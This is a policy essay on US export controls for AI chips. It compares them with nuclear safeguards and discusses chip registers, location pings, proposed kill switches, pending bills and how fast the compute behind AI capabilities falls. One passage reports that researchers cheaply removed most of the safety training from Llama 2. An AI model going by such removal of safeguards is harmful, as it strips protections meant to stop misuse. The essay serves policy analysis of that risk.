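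BIS wants companies to report themselves if they violated the older control as BIS now interprets it. National Law Review mocks the claim that a ban had existed since 2023 with few people noticing, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past data centres contestable. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that US controls before November did not prevent data centres from providing remote access. An operator that relied on BIS's published advice has a good defence against a criminal charge, since prosecutors would have to prove a wilful violation. It may still prefer not to challenge BIS's interpretation, because BIS decides whether it can buy more chips.

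Challenging the rule in court would also be harder than challenging most regulations. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's actions under it from the statute that normally governs judicial review of federal agencies. A company could still argue that BIS exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but courts apply a demanding standard to such claims.

### Deadlines in early 2027

Data centres that were providing restricted companies with large amounts of computing power before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they face "future export restrictions". WilmerHale note that the rule does not identify which legal prohibition such a licence would lift. Legal 500 observe that it also leaves unclear what happens to an operator that applies on time but gets no answer before the deadline.

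BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It could change the threshold, explain how it will judge applications, or clarify the recommender exception. But the licence deadline is only 29 days after the comment period ends, so in practice operators have to apply under the rule as it stands or start moving their Chinese customers elsewhere.

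## How nuclear material is controlled, and what the same controls would mean for chips

The November 2026 rule regulates who buys or rents AI chips and relies on exporters and data-centre operators to do most of the checking. Governments control nuclear material more tightly, keeping accounts of it from the plant that produces it to the reactor that consumes it. International inspectors check those accounts against the material itself. To treat chips the same way, a government would need similar rules for ownership, resale, inspection and quantity. Some of these rules partly exist, others are in bills before Congress, and a few depend on hardware that nobody has built.

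### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, all of which had tested a nuclear device before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge for that purpose.

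Iran has long argued that Article IV includes a right to enrich uranium. American governments have generally denied this, because the article does not mention enrichment and a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. A similar promise for chips would raise a dispute over whether a right to peaceful AI includes training large models at home or only renting access to someone else's.

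American chip policy has included parts of such a bargain. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, offered governments a larger allocation in return for security promises. But the US government set those terms alone and later dropped them, whereas treaty members can invoke Article IV as a right.

### Safeguards and material accountancy

Article III requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each government keeps records of all its nuclear material in peaceful use and reports changes. IAEA inspectors check the records, measure samples, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits.

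The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb. It sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). At 90 per cent enrichment, about 28 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235. These amounts include material lost in manufacturing, so a finished bomb can contain less. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

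To find out whether anything is missing, inspectors use material accountancy, which works much like stocktaking in a shop. They calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg, ships 850 kg and has 341 kg left at the end:

MUF = 300 + 900 − 850 − 341 = 9 kg

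This is more than a significant quantity, but it doesn't prove theft. Plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, and every measurement has some error. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 5 kg, a plant with no theft would show a gap of 9 kg or more about once in 28 years. A plant that separates 8,000 kg a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. At plants of that size, the IAEA depends heavily on seals, cameras and frequent visits as well as the accounts.

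### Conditions of sale and physical protection

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. Under its guidelines, members agree to sell only if the buyer's government rules out nuclear explosives, accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities, protects the material, and imposes the same conditions on anyone it resells to. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own laws. In 2008 the group exempted India from the requirement to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, largely because the United States wanted nuclear trade with India.

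The United States sets stricter terms. Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement with a foreign government before major nuclear exports. The partner must normally get American consent before it passes the material to a third country, enriches it or extracts plutonium from the spent fuel. The consent rights also cover plutonium that American fuel produces in a foreign reactor, much as the foreign direct product rule covers chips made abroad. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates went further and gave up enrichment and plutonium extraction on its territory.

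An international convention also sets standards for guards, barriers and transport. The strictest standards apply to 2 kg or more of plutonium, or 5 kg or more of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These amounts are well below a significant quantity, which makes sense because a thief could combine material from several small thefts.

### How well the nuclear controls have worked

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Controls are only part of the reason the number stayed low, since many governments never wanted a bomb, or went without one because they trusted an American promise to defend them. But the controls made secret programmes slower, more expensive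 and easier for other countries to detect.

The controls also failed badly in three cases. Iraq was a treaty member and accepted inspections, but before 1991 it ran a secret enrichment programme in places it had not declared, and the IAEA checked only declared material. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

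The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company in the 1970s and later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network ordered parts from a factory in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai, so exporting countries were unlikely to recognize a centrifuge plant from any one sale.

In North Korea, inspectors did find evidence of cheating. Their samples in 1992 did not match the government's account of how much plutonium it had extracted. North Korea refused further access, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments knew about the problem for years but could not agree on a way to stop it.

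### Which of these controls exist for chips

| Nuclear control | Counterpart for chips | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National accounts of all material | Register of chips and their owners | Proposed; BIS has partial records |
| Notice of transfers | Notice of resale | Proposed; exists where a resale needs a licence |
| IAEA inspections | Inspections of data centres | Occasional; proposed as one option in a bill |
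| Seals and cameras | Location verification | Voluntary in some places; proposed as one option in a bill |
| Consent to pass material on | Re-export licences | Exists for some destinations and buyers |
| Consent to enrich | Consent to serve certain customers | Exists for large-scale rental to companies from Macau and arms-embargoed countries |
| Significant quantity | Number of chips that triggers an inspection | Does not exist |
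| Physical protection | Security rules for data centres | No general rule |

American law is strongest on consent, thanks to the foreign direct product rule. BIS does much less to check where the chips are.

### Counting chips

A data centre can make its accounts balance exactly, unlike a plant that handles plutonium powder, because chips are separate objects that a register could list by serial number. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia starts the year with 20,000 H100s, receives 5,000, sends 300 faulty ones back to the maker and has 23,900 at the end. It should have 24,700. Measurement error cannot explain the missing 800, so either the records are wrong or someone has removed the chips. Epoch AI did a rough version of this calculation for Megaspeed.

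Nobody has set a number of missing chips that should trigger an inspection. The nearest figure is BIS's licensing threshold of about 758 H100s. Grunewald and Fist's proposed notification rule would start at a similar level, 100 servers with eight chips each, or 800 chips.

If regulators used 758 H100s as their significant quantity, an inspector could check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. If 758 were missing from a data centre that should have 100,000, the chance of finding at least one missing chip by checking n serial numbers at random would be about 1 − (1 − 0.00758)ⁿ, or 90 per cent with 300 checks. The inspector would need a reliable register to sample from, and proof that scrapped chips had been destroyed. Otherwise, an operator could report 1,000 working chips as broken and sell them.

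Inspections require no new technology. Ansari (2026) surveys 20 ways to monitor and control chips in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and rates inspections as ready for use, but warns that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could also miss undeclared sites, as the IAEA did in Iraq. Ansari notes that electricity use and infrared images can reveal hidden data centres, but power use alone does not distinguish AI training from weather or physics simulations. Ansari found no study measuring how often it would raise false alarms.

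### Showing where a chip is

Location verification could replace some visits. The usual proposal is a ping test, which relies on the same timing method that BIS suggested under the AI Diffusion Rule. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. The chip's distance from the server is at most:

distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

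A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 km away, so if the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China. Ruling out China is harder with a server in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, because the reply would have to arrive within about one millisecond. A slow reply proves little, since a busy network can also cause delay. The test also fails if someone extracts the secret key and lets another machine answer in the chip's place.

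Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, which is little compared with the roughly $5 million price of 200 H100s. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also found that pings were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

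In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called a bill's proposed chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, claims that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

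Nvidia's own products are better evidence that chips can be tracked. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that can show customers which country their chips are in. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since announced that it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify their chips' locations. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for customers who cooperate, but nobody has yet shown how well it would work against a smuggler who tampers with the hardware.

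### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. The version introduced in May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip, according to the text published by the U.S. Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026 by a vote of 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

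In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a similar text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, for the House's annual defence bill. It would give the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre chips exported to, or resold in, any foreign country. The mechanism could be periodic inspections, a ping test or another method the department finds reliable. In some cases, an American company could instead certify that it still had all its chips.

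The bill would therefore apply more widely than the November rule, covering sales in Germany as well as Malaysia. It would also be milder, because honest buyers would not have to wait for a licence. The department could set stricter checks where it saw a greater risk of diversion. It would also have to report on whether to relax export controls for chips with security mechanisms. Looser controls would give buyers a reason to accept the mechanisms.

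The bill would allow but not require the department to keep a register of each chip's location and user. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the register should be compulsory. This is a fair point, because inspectors and ping tests both need a complete list of chips to check against. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections, whereas nuclear inspectors make some visits at random or at short notice. Advance warning would help a chip operator less than a weapons laboratory, because the operator would have to bring missing chips back, while the laboratory would only have to hide something. But the operator could borrow chips from a neighbour unless inspectors also checked serial numbers.

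The bill seems to have become weaker as it moved through Congress. In the committee text that Rehman quotes, the department's final rule had to require companies to report when a check failed to rule out that a chip had been diverted. Under Huizenga's text, the rule "may" include this requirement but doesn't have to. Without such reports, BIS might not learn that a chip had stopped responding to checks.

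### Controls built into the hardware

Tracking can show that a chip is in the wrong country, but it cannot switch the chip off. BIS could end up in a similar position to the governments that knew North Korea was cheating. It could refuse the buyer more chips or prosecute the seller, but the missing chips would keep working. The Chip Security Act does not direct the department to require kill switches. Foster plans to go further with a 2027 bill that, according to Infobae, would require each advanced chip to verify its operating licence before connecting.

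Engineers have proposed several ways to build such limits into chips. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie in which thousands of small circuits would each control a vital part of the chip and stop working unless they regularly received a signed licence. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up about half a per cent of an H100. The circuits could also count operations, which would let a regulator limit how much computing a chip does as well as where it is located.

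Nobody has built a working prototype of this kind of control. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely. If companies started now, the controls would become common between about 2032 and 2034. Foreign buyers might refuse chips that the US government could switch off. Ansari thinks regulators should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as IAEA seals do, because no design can resist every attack by a determined state.

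In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose international oversight of chip factories and a register of factories, chips and data centres. Inspectors would also take about one in every thousand finished devices for detailed testing. If a factory had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. The testing would be less useful against someone who wanted to steal a single AI model, which Aarne and Petrie note might take only one compromised chip.

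### Reviewing chip sales like arms sales

Since 1976, the US president has had to notify Congress before approving major arms sales, and Congress can block a sale by passing a joint resolution. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would apply the same procedure to AI chips for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and any other arms-embargoed country that the State Department designates.

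A June version of *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) sets out the procedure. BIS would have to send Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days during the summer. BIS would name the buyer and quantity, and certify that the sale would not help a hostile army or leave American customers short of chips. The bill would also cancel existing licences. Under such a law, Congress could have examined the Trump administration's approvals for Chinese buyers. Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026, and that Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China.

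The bill would require BIS to refuse a licence for any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, and for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more. A new chip with a third of the H200's performance could not go to China, even though the H200 itself still could after review. The aim is to stop manufacturers from designing new products just below the limit, as Nvidia has done before.

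The record on arms sales gives little reason to think that congressional review itself would stop many chip exports. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, reports that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales and that none has blocked one, largely because the president can veto them. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. From January the Democrats will have at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, so they would need many Republican votes to override one.

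Khawam argues that committees have their real influence earlier, when officials consult them in private and often delay a sale that a senior member opposes. The bill does not create that informal process, and an administration that dislikes the bill might refuse to take part. The formal notices would still be useful because they would reveal sales before the chips shipped.

The review would cover only sales to hostile countries. For other countries, the June version would make some exports easier by exempting trusted American companies from certain licences if they kept control of the chips and had at least half their computing power in the United States. Unlike a nuclear-style system, it would not trace chips after a sale to Malaysia. The two approaches are compatible, and the nuclear system also includes congressional review, since Congress can block a Section 123 agreement before it takes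 effect.

Opponents cite what happened after Congress put commercial satellites under arms-export rules in 1998. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for that change writes that foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. The comparison is a weak argument against the review of chip sales to China, because the satellite rules also burdened sales to friendly countries. It applies better to the Chip Security Act, whose requirements would also cover chips for allies.

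Supporters are trying to attach both bills to the annual defence bill, which the president would find hard to veto. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version already included them, while Newsroom America described the Chip Security Act as only under consideration. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were also circulating a revised AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65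 per cent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

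## Are AI chips like enriched uranium? The argument premise by premise

Registers, inspections and consent rules for AI chips would be expensive and intrusive. People who want them usually point to uranium and plutonium, which governments have counted and guarded for decades. Their argument works only if chips resemble fissile material in the ways that make nuclear controls effective.

### The argument and the people who make it

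An early version of the argument appeared in a forum essay, *Bring ban faster SIMD semiconductors into the Overton window*, which calls SIMD chips "the enriched uranium of AI". SIMD processors, which include GPUs, apply one instruction to many numbers at once. The author notes that research took less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's budget, and thinks the design of a language model is about as simple as the physics of a basic bomb. Even if governments persuaded 99 per cent of AI researchers to stop, the other 1 per cent could carry on. But chip production depends on hundreds of thousands of people and a few irreplaceable suppliers, and governments know where to find them. The author wanted a worldwide ban on faster SIMD chips, or severe regulation of them, to become a respectable policy option.

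Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the comparison better known in a 2025 paper on strategy for superintelligence. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, tracking where they are and keeping them from terrorists and rogue states. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner explains that they would also lock down model weights and build safeguards into the models, and stresses that they aimed these measures only at malicious actors. They proposed deterrence for rivalry between great powers, with each state expecting its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate AI.

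Others apply the comparison to states. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called such comparisons "stupid" in a talk at Stanford, according to *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* (Tom's Hardware).

The argument therefore has two versions, which lead to different rules. One is for keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and rogue states, and the other is for limiting how much compute states in general can acquire. A terrorist group could rent a warehouse in Belgium, so a government worried about terrorists would have to track chips everywhere, including at home. A government trying to hold back a rival state could concentrate on that state and the countries through which chips reach it.

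Both versions rest on four premises:

1. Nobody can get a dangerous AI capability without a lot of compute, just as nobody can build a nuclear bomb without fissile material.
2. Chips are physical objects that governments can count and that few companies can make.
3. Officials can tell dangerous uses of chips from harmless ones.
4. The possible harm is grave enough to justify the cost of control.

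### Does a dangerous model need many chips?

The first developer to reach a new level of AI ability usually needs a great many chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues until 2030, the largest runs will use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's.

But compute has no critical mass. A bomb with half the plutonium it needs won't produce a nuclear explosion, but a developer with half the compute can still train a somewhat weaker model, or the same model later. In *Jensen Huang*, a podcast interview from April 2026, Dwarkesh Patel put the uranium comparison to Huang, who called it "a lousy analogy". Huang argued that China already had more than enough compute to do the things Patel feared. Patel replied that there was no threshold, and that any extra compute helps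 a country train a better model or run more copies of it.

Patel was probably right about how AI works, but his reply weakens the comparison he was defending. If every extra chip helps a little, controls can delay a rival from getting dangerous AI but cannot prevent it. Delay can still be valuable. Patel's example was Anthropic's Mythos, a model good at finding security flaws in software. Because an American company built such a model first, it could withhold the model while others fixed their software.

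A buyer with too few chips can also make up for the shortage by running them longer. At full speed, 758 H100s can do in about six months what 10,000 do in two weeks. A thief with too little plutonium gains nothing by waiting. In this respect a chip is more like a centrifuge, which can enrich one batch of uranium after another, than like the uranium itself. Exporting countries control centrifuges too, so this difference barely weakens the case for controls.

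### A limit of 10,000 chips, three years later

The amount of compute needed for a given ability also falls as researchers find better methods. Suppose that training a model able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus takes 10,000 H100s for a few weeks, and that a government controls purchases of that size. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the number of H100s needed for the same run after t years is:

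N = 10,000 ÷ gᵗ

With g = 3, the model needs 3,333 chips after one year, 1,111 after two and 370 after three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a rounded version, in which a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 takes about 1,000 in 2024. It also estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year as the year before, so the model's hardware cost falls by a factor of 3.9 a year (3 × 1.3). At $25,000 per H100, the first group would have needed $250 million of chips. Three years later, a group could buy enough computing power for about $4.2 million.

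For plutonium to follow the same path, the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to cut its significant quantity from 8 kg to about 300 grams in three years. Bomb designers have learned to use less material than the Nagasaki bomb contained, but the physics of the chain reaction limits how little they can use. Toner imagines a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept dropping. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

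Enrichment has become easier too, though that change took decades. Centrifuge plants need far less space and electricity than the enrichment plants of the 1940s, which helped Pakistan and others build them in secret.

### How fast the requirement falls

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, based on models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of ability by combining their scores on 38 tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues found faster gains than earlier researchers had, but their results were broadly consistent with the earlier ones.

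MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute followers need to match a level of AI capability someone else has already reached falls 16- to 60-fold a year. That rate matters for a fixed limit on chips. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for strict limits on AI. The estimate uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

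Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the 179-model comparison, agreed that threefold a year was too low for this kind of catching up. But a reader commenting on the forum copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought even 16- to 26-fold was too high, though reasonable for the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given test score. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute requirement falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

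The table shows how many H100s would be needed for the work that first took 10,000:

| Yearly fall | Basis | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 3-fold | Ho's 2024 estimate | 3,333 | 1,111 | 370 |
| 6-fold | High end, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1,667 | 278 | 46 |
| 10-fold | Possible, according to Epoch AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
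| 16-fold | Low end, MIRI | 625 | 39 | 2 |
| 60-fold | High end, MIRI | 167 | 3 | Under 1 |

The last row is hard to believe as a three-year forecast, because one chip would have to do the work of 216,000. But even a twofold fall would make the original limit badly outdated within three years.

The government could lower its limit each year to keep up. At the threefold rate, this would bring the Swiss university from the earlier example, with its 500 H100s, under control in the third year. The government could also leave the limit unchanged and accept that it no longer protects against the original danger. The November 2026 rule applies at 758 chips. The model would need fewer than that after about two years and four months at the threefold rate, or 13 months at the tenfold rate.

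The cause of the gains matters as much as their speed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many of the measured gains may result from growth in compute, because some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If so, a group with only 370 chips would benefit less from the new methods than the table implies, and a chip limit would stay effective for longer. Epoch AI thinks better training data may explain most of the gains. That would be worse for chip controls, because a small group that obtained a copy of the data could benefit immediately.

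### Falling behind the leaders

A falling requirement weakens controls much less if they aim to keep a rival state behind. Toner distinguishes between a fixed level of capability and the frontier, the best anyone can do at the time. If the largest training run starts at 10,000 H100s and grows fivefold a year, it will use the equivalent of 1.25 million after three years. A country still limited to 10,000 would then have 27 times the compute needed to train the original dangerous model, but less than 1 per cent of the leader's compute.

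If two countries adopt the same better methods, the one with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective compute. Huang argued in the interview with Patel that most advances in AI had come from algorithms, and that Chinese researchers invent clever ones partly because they are short of chips. A country with better algorithms could narrow the gap, but rivals can copy methods once they are published, and researchers need chips to test new ones.

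Toner therefore rejects chip controls as a permanent defence against terrorists. She thinks the controls could reduce the number of groups able to build the largest clusters, which may contain hundreds of thousands of chips, but would not stop someone from putting eight GPUs in a basement.

### Copied weights and open models

Anyone with a copy of a finished model's weights can skip the training. The 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes 10,000 H100s to train in two weeks but only five to run. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the weights to 100 gigabytes, which fit on two H100s, usually with a small loss of quality.

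Bomb designs can be copied too, but they are useless without fissile material. A leaked model is more like fissile material that a thief could copy for free. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) argues that export controls cannot keep up with a technology that is "cheap to copy". Safety training offers little protection once someone has the weights. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues used one GPU and less than $200 to remove most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2.

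Often nobody needs to steal a model's weights, because companies publish them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They conclude that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium. That goes too far for training frontier models, where chips clearly are a bottleneck, but it describes well the position of a terrorist who can download a model.

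Chips still limit how many copies of a leaked model someone can run at once. An attacker can run one copy on five H100s, but a government that wanted 1,000 copies to search for flaws in foreign software would need 5,000 H100s. Chip controls can therefore restrict large-scale misuse even after the weights have leaked.

Chip controls can also delay the spread of AI capabilities. Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". In that time, hospitals can improve their computer security and DNA suppliers can screen orders. She supports limited measures to lengthen it. A delay of a few months is worth having if people use it to prepare, but it cannot justify a system as permanent and intrusive as the one for nuclear materials.

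Governments could lengthen the delay by forbidding companies to publish weights. But they would then be restricting information, which the forum essayist hoped to avoid by controlling hardware.

### Can governments count chips and stop others making them?

This premise is the strongest of the four. Chips are easier to count than plutonium powder, and their makers depend on a handful of suppliers. But there are a great many chips, and a single Gulf partnership plans to import 500,000 a year. Chips are also not radioactive, so detectors at ports cannot distinguish them from other electronics, and a second-hand buyer can use them without building a special plant.

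Unlike nuclear material, AI chips can be used remotely. A company can train a model on chips in a foreign data centre, but building a bomb requires physical possession of the plutonium. An inspector could therefore find every chip in its place and still not know who had been using it. But the operator can cut off a remote customer's access immediately, which a country cannot do to a buyer once it has shipped the plutonium.

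Huang's main objection was that China can make the chips itself. He told Patel that Huawei had shipped millions, and that China could make up for older technology by connecting more chips and using its plentiful electricity. Patel replied that Huawei's 910C chip had a third to a half of the H200's performance, and that founders of Chinese AI companies complain of a shortage of compute. He also asked how Huang could claim both that Chinese companies would manage without Nvidia and that they wanted its chips because they were better. Huang answered that buyers without a better choice take the only one they have. That makes his two claims consistent, but it also implies that the controls leave Chinese companies with worse chips.

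Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute also suggests that China does not yet produce enough chips to meet its demand. That could change within a few years, and controls on China would then achieve much less. Controls on countries without leading chip factories, such as Brazil or the United Arab Emirates, would still have some effect unless China began to export chips in quantity. Nuclear controls have a similar weakness, since Pakistan and North Korea eventually produced their own fissile material.

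### Old chips and old plutonium

Plutonium-239, the isotope used in bombs, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Material hidden in the 1970s could still go into a weapon after chemical cleaning, so inspectors have to worry about every old discrepancy.

Chips age much faster than enriched uranium. Nvidia's B300 scores about 3.4 times as high on total processing performance as the H100, which came out a few years earlier. If the compute used in the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year, a smuggled stock that matched the largest run when it arrived would have less than 1 per cent of the compute of the largest run three years later. Past failures to keep chips from rival states therefore matter less to a government that wants to keep those states behind. If the government stops the supply today, a rival's position begins to weaken even if the rival keeps every chip it has.

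Chip ageing is much less help to a government worried about terrorists. An old H100 performs as many operations as it did when new, and better methods let those operations achieve more. At the threefold yearly rate, one H100 can do after three years what took 27 at the start. Data centres also sell their old chips when they buy new ones, so small groups can get them cheaply, just when tracking each chip seems least worthwhile. In April 2026 Huang told Patel that most current models had been trained on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so older chips can evidently remain useful for years.

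### Can officials tell dangerous uses from harmless ones?

Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while bomb makers want about 90 per cent. An inspector can measure the difference from a sample. Governments can also supervise a few hundred reactors without monitoring the millions of people who use the electricity, because nobody can make a bomb out of electricity.

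An H100 does the same kind of arithmetic for a drug company as for someone designing a virus. The forum essay lists video games, cryptocurrency mining and AI as the main uses of SIMD chips, but this leaves out weather forecasting and medical imaging, and AI itself has many civil uses. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten feared that strict controls would permanently put useful home computers out of reach, and another agreed, calling AI chips "omni-use". Huang told Patel that the uranium argument would apply equally to ordinary processors, memory chips and electricity. Patel pointed out that the United States already restricts the technology for making advanced memory. But those restrictions, like the ones on AI chips, sort goods by performance and destination, and officials still cannot see how buyers will use them.

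When regulators can't tell what chips will be used for, the number of chips in an order and their performance are partial clues. A household does not buy 10,000 H100s, and US rules exempt gaming chips below a TPP of 4,800. *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*, an interview with the researcher Lennart Heim, acknowledges in its introduction that chips, unlike uranium, are everywhere, but suggests that limiting access to supercomputers may be the best chance of control. That approach is reasonable for frontier models.

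It works less well for a fixed capability, because the number of chips needed keeps falling. The 370 H100s needed after three years in the example have an aggregate TPP of about 5.9 million, the same as about 1,220 gaming chips just under the exemption limit. The gaming chips would train the model more slowly, because they have less memory and slower connections, but a government determined to guard that capability would eventually have to consider them. The fear about home computers is exaggerated under present rules, but it could come true under a fixed-capability policy.

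Research reactors posed a similar problem, because many of them used to run on highly enriched uranium. Governments converted dozens of them to fuel that is unsuitable for bombs, and most of the research continued. But nobody knows how to make a chip that can train only harmless models. The closest attempt was the 2022 limit on data exchange between chips, which Nvidia soon got around with the H800.

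Without a test for how chips are used, officials must go by who the user is. The November 2026 rule does this for companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. This can work against a state whose companies have known owners, but works much less well against a terrorist with a clean passport and a credit card. More intrusive checks on what customers are computing could help, but they would expose the private work of many honest companies. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that limiting the spread of AI also blocks good uses and becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

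### Is the harm grave enough?

A nuclear bomb can destroy a city, as happened in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An AI model produces text or computer code, or operates other software, and much of the harm depends on what happens next. Kapoor and Narayanan note that someone planning a biological attack would still have to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skills. Governments can intervene at each step, whether or not the attacker used AI. The two researchers also point out that software tools have for years found security flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders gained an advantage by using them on their own systems.

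This history is encouraging, but it does not show that defenders will always adapt in time. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. Toner is more worried. She accepts that one AI-assisted attack could kill thousands or even millions of people, and thinks society might fail to adapt if several new dangers arrived within a few years. She objects to the uranium comparison because she thinks the proposed controls would fail to prevent such an attack, and she wants governments to spend much more on other defences.

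Patel says AI is not a nuclear weapon but "enables a weapon of a kind". That seems about right for models that can find serious security flaws, and it supports some precautions. But a government can't use it to decide how much to spend, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a catastrophic attack is or how much chip controls would reduce the risk. Supporters of nuclear controls could show far more easily what they were trying to prevent.

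### Power for whoever controls the supply

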